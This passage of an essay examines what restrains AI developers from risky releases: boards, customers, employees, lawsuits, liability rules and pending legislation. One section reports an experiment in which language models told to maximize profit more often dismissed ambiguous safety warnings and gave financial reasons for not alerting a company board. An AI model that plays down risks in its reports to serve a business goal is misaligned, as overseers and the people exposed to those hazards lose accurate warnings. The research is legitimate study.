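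Managers normally decide whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make the danger unavoidable. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask the finance chief to calculate the cost of a 90-day delay. If the company cannot afford the delay, its safety policy depends on nothing going wrong.

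### Harms that customers notice

If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files or a support chatbot invents a refund policy, the customer sees the damage and can switch suppliers. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's focus on safety had helped it win large companies as customers, because many safety measures also made its models more reliable and easier to control.

Research priorities before mid-2024 fit this pattern. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. The largest group, 39 percent, was about improving the use of human feedback in training, which also makes chatbots more helpful. None covered the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, or how to control a model that its developer does not trust. The companies may have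 done such work without publishing it.

Customers are much worse at punishing harms that they enjoy or never see. Someone who asks a chatbot to make every decision may find it increasingly hard to stop, and so keep paying for a subscription. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan pleases its user until the business fails. A criminal who gets a model to write working malware has no reason to cancel, and victims who aren't customers can't punish the developer by cancelling.

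The states' lawsuits against OpenAI are largely about harms of this kind. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". If the allegations are true, the market could not be relied on to correct the problem, because people whose delusions a chatbot confirms may be the least likely to complain about it.

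A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records that customers never see. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the developers have full logs of how people use their models. The study examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial use. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but the universities' figure was only 6 percent, so a shortage of data may matter as much as the companies' wish to avoid bad news.

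### Employees with shares and doubts

Employees can discover a danger before any customer does, but many own shares. In the example of the $1.5 trillion company, an employee with $5 million of stock would gain $95,000 on average from the release. An employee who objects may also lose their job, while the benefit of a safer model goes mostly to other people.

Some employees act on their fears anyway. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes a warning that developers are "gambling with our lives". *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10 percent within ten years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. People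 who think the risk is high may still stay because they believe a careful developer makes the world safer.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if it becomes necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among those who signed. Their request is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence that they would give anything up. No developer would lose customers to a rival in a slowdown that applied to everyone, and employees run little risk by signing what their own bosses have signed.

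Challenging an employer over something specific is riskier. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and say the company put its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was how the researcher had communicated with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

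Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, but the case shows why they cannot rely on employees to warn them. What employees know about a danger is usually confidential, so a company can treat a warning as a leak. The three researchers also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

Employees have more power when they act together or choose where to work, though in November 2023 OpenAI's staff used that power to bring back the chief executive the board had dismissed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a gentler kind of pressure, in which he asks recruits who say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, rivals nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026),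 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about.

### Language models told to pursue profit

AI models are taking over some of the work of employees who might raise an alarm. Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A model has no shares to protect, but its instructions can still affect what it reports.

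*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which eight models worked as assistants at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read one of three documents containing an ambiguous warning sign. In one, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below a reporting threshold. Another described a cluster of near misses on one shift, and the third described a bathroom cleaner on the border between two hazard categories. In every document, an expert at the company offered a reassuring explanation.

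One version of the instructions included no business goal. A second said that the model's primary objective was to maximize profitability, and warned it against both raising routine matters and missing serious ones. A third also described the consequences of each mistake. Each combination of model, document and instructions ran 50 times, for 3,600 trials in total.

| Instruction | Runs that advised telling the board | Change in judgments that dismissed the risk |
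|---|---|---|
| No business goal | 74.4% | – |
| Maximize profit | 60.5% | +6.8 percentage points |
| Maximize profit, with the costs of both mistakes | 66.0% | +5.4 percentage points |

The models' written reasoning acknowledged the risk more than 99 percent of the time, but it more often gave financial reasons for dismissing the risk when the models had a profit goal.

When told to maximize profit, models from OpenAI and xAI became more likely to dismiss the risk, by more than 15 percentage points, while those from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba hardly changed. When a danger was obvious, such as an immediate fire hazard, every model raised it regardless of its instructions. In a small follow-up, giving OpenAI's model more time to reason cut the effect from about 20 points to 3. All eight models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

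The documents were deliberately ambiguous, so the experiment shows that a profit goal changes models' judgments but does not show that the new judgments are wrong. A sensible reviewer could have decided either way. The experiment also gives little support for a broader purpose as a solution. In another test with four of the models, a profit goal raised dismissals by 8.3 points and a goal of serving stakeholders by 6.4, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. A goal of safety alone barely changed dismissals.

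### Strine's case for outside rules

People who own no shares in a developer, buy nothing from it and do not work there depend mainly on governments to restrain it. Leo Strine, the former chief justice of Delaware, argues for regulation in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025). He rejects as "nonsense" the theory that shareholders profit only after a company has satisfied everyone with a legitimate claim. Companies that sold tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol paid out profits for years, and their shareholders kept the money even though the companies often never paid for the damage.

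Strine compares business to a football match with a poor referee, in which even the cleanest players commit fouls by the second half to keep up. He expects investors to put similar pressure on AI companies, because large funds want quick returns and can replace managers who do not deliver them.

Strine's main remedy is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was not careless. Someone hit by a driverless car cannot be expected to prove what was wrong with its software. Strine would apply this rule at first, and later perhaps excuse companies that can show their AI is safer than human judgment. He would also stop companies from using small subsidiaries to avoid liability. If a subsidiary could not pay, its parent would have to, and if no company in the chain had enough money, the individual investors would have to pay.

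Strict liability can put safer products at a disadvantage. Suppose human drivers cause ten accidents in a town each year, and driverless cars would cause five. If human drivers pay only when they were careless, but the maker of the driverless cars pays for every accident, the maker may pay more even though its cars are safer. This is a reason to relax the rule once there is good evidence of safety, as Strine suggests. His rule also wouldn't stop the $100 trillion gamble unless investors had enough money left to pay.

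He also wants countries to work together, because dangerous AI "will be dangerous everywhere on the globe". One government may not be enough. In the example, if all the developer's shareholders lived in one country that would suffer a quarter of the harm, that country's expected loss would be $25 billion, less than its shareholders' expected gain of $28.5 billion. A government that counted only its own people would allow the release.

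Governments can also use their power against restraint, as the Pentagon did when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August 2026, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

### Slowing down alone or together

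Developers say that competition stops them from slowing down alone. Imagine two developers that each have a model ready and could spend three more months testing it. If only one releases now, it takes $20 billion of business from the other. If both release or both wait, neither takes business from the other, but an accident is less likely if both wait. Each does better by releasing, whatever the other does, but both might welcome a law that made them wait. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the industry in much the same way.

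Anthropic has moved towards this position over the past year. When it loosened its commitment to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. GovAI, a research organization, largely accepted the reasoning but noted that many companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's. In June 2026, Anthropic said in a report that it would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

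Anthropic takes a similar position in its prospectus. In passages quoted by Lansing (2026) in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, the company says it has advocated industry-wide standards so that AI's abilities do not advance faster than the safety work they require. It tells investors that such rules could slow its growth. It also warns that regulators may treat it more strictly than less transparent competitors because it discloses more, which gives it another reason to want the same rules for everyone.

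Anthropic does accept some limits on its own. It has let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the company already applies a 14-day version of the legal "speed limit" that Amodei wants on AI improving itself. These measures burden Anthropic less than a long pause would.

The argument that a lone pause achieves little is reasonable, but it leaves out the leader's effect on its rivals. Amodei says that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that slowed down would take some pressure off its rivals, even if they did not stop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but doubts that the company winning the race should decide how it is run. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a summary of that article, adds that Amodei was not worried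 enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. It also criticizes the comparison between outside evaluators and bank regulators, because bank regulators are backed by government penalties.

### Who writes the rules

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Lansing, the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. The Next Web reported that officials would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and that safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

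A judge would probably not call a 0.1 percent chance of disaster "imminent", so the release in the example could go ahead despite an expected harm of $100 billion. A regulator that could weigh the size of a harm as well as its likelihood would be better able to stop the release.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) argues for a single federal law to replace state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that states have an opportunity, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens unless Congress acts. By November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard and leave states free to go further in most areas.

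Zephyr Teachout is suspicious of what AI companies are asking for. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she says they want immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own and freedom from state laws. The request for immunity has some logic, because two competitors that privately agreed to delay their products might break competition law. But they would not need immunity if a law required both to wait.

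Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability law. He says developers should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed an AI safety law. Strine would initially make them pay even when they had taken reasonable care. If a model wiped a stranger's medical records even though its developer had taken every reasonable precaution, the developer would owe the stranger full compensation under Strine's rule but nothing under Amodei's.

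Congress has not chosen between them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. How close that comes to Strine's rule depends on whether a developer could avoid liability by showing it had been careful.

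### What each purpose asks of the state

Friedman's doctrine depends the most on regulation, because he told executives to pursue profit within rules set by others. If no law forbids the $30 billion release and it involves no deception, an executive who cancels it to protect strangers is, in Friedman's terms, taxing the shareholders. Friedman would leave the matter to legislators. Anthropic's preference for industry-wide rules is close to this position, although its charter gives its directors much more freedom to act alone.

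Legal rules are a weaker restraint because companies help to write them. A law against the release would cost the shareholders $28.5 billion on average, so a company that cared only about profit could spend billions on lobbying and still gain if it blocked the law. Strine would therefore let companies spend money on politics only under a plan that a large majority of shareholders had approved.

A company's purpose may also affect how much liability people think it should bear. Nottingham contrasts two approaches in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?* One treats developers as ordinary profit-seekers, makes them pay for harm and subsidizes innovation openly. The other treats them as public-interest bodies and spares them costly liability because they do not keep all the value they create. The first is safer for the public because it makes clear who is paying for the risk.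 Victims of an accident lose just as much if the developer has a mission, and a public benefit corporation still has shareholders who profit if nothing goes wrong.

Under a customer-first view, the state can leave the lost files to competition and concentrate on dependence, deception and harm to third parties. Under the shareholder welfare view, the state should make sure that investors learn about harm to outsiders and can vote on it, though people who own no shares would still need separate protection.

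The stakeholder view allows directors to cancel the release without waiting for a law, but does not require them to. In 1932, Berle asked for enforceable duties to people other than shareholders. A rule barring developers from releasing their most powerful models without an independent evaluator's approval would create such a duty, and it would bind a board regardless of what the board thought the company was for.
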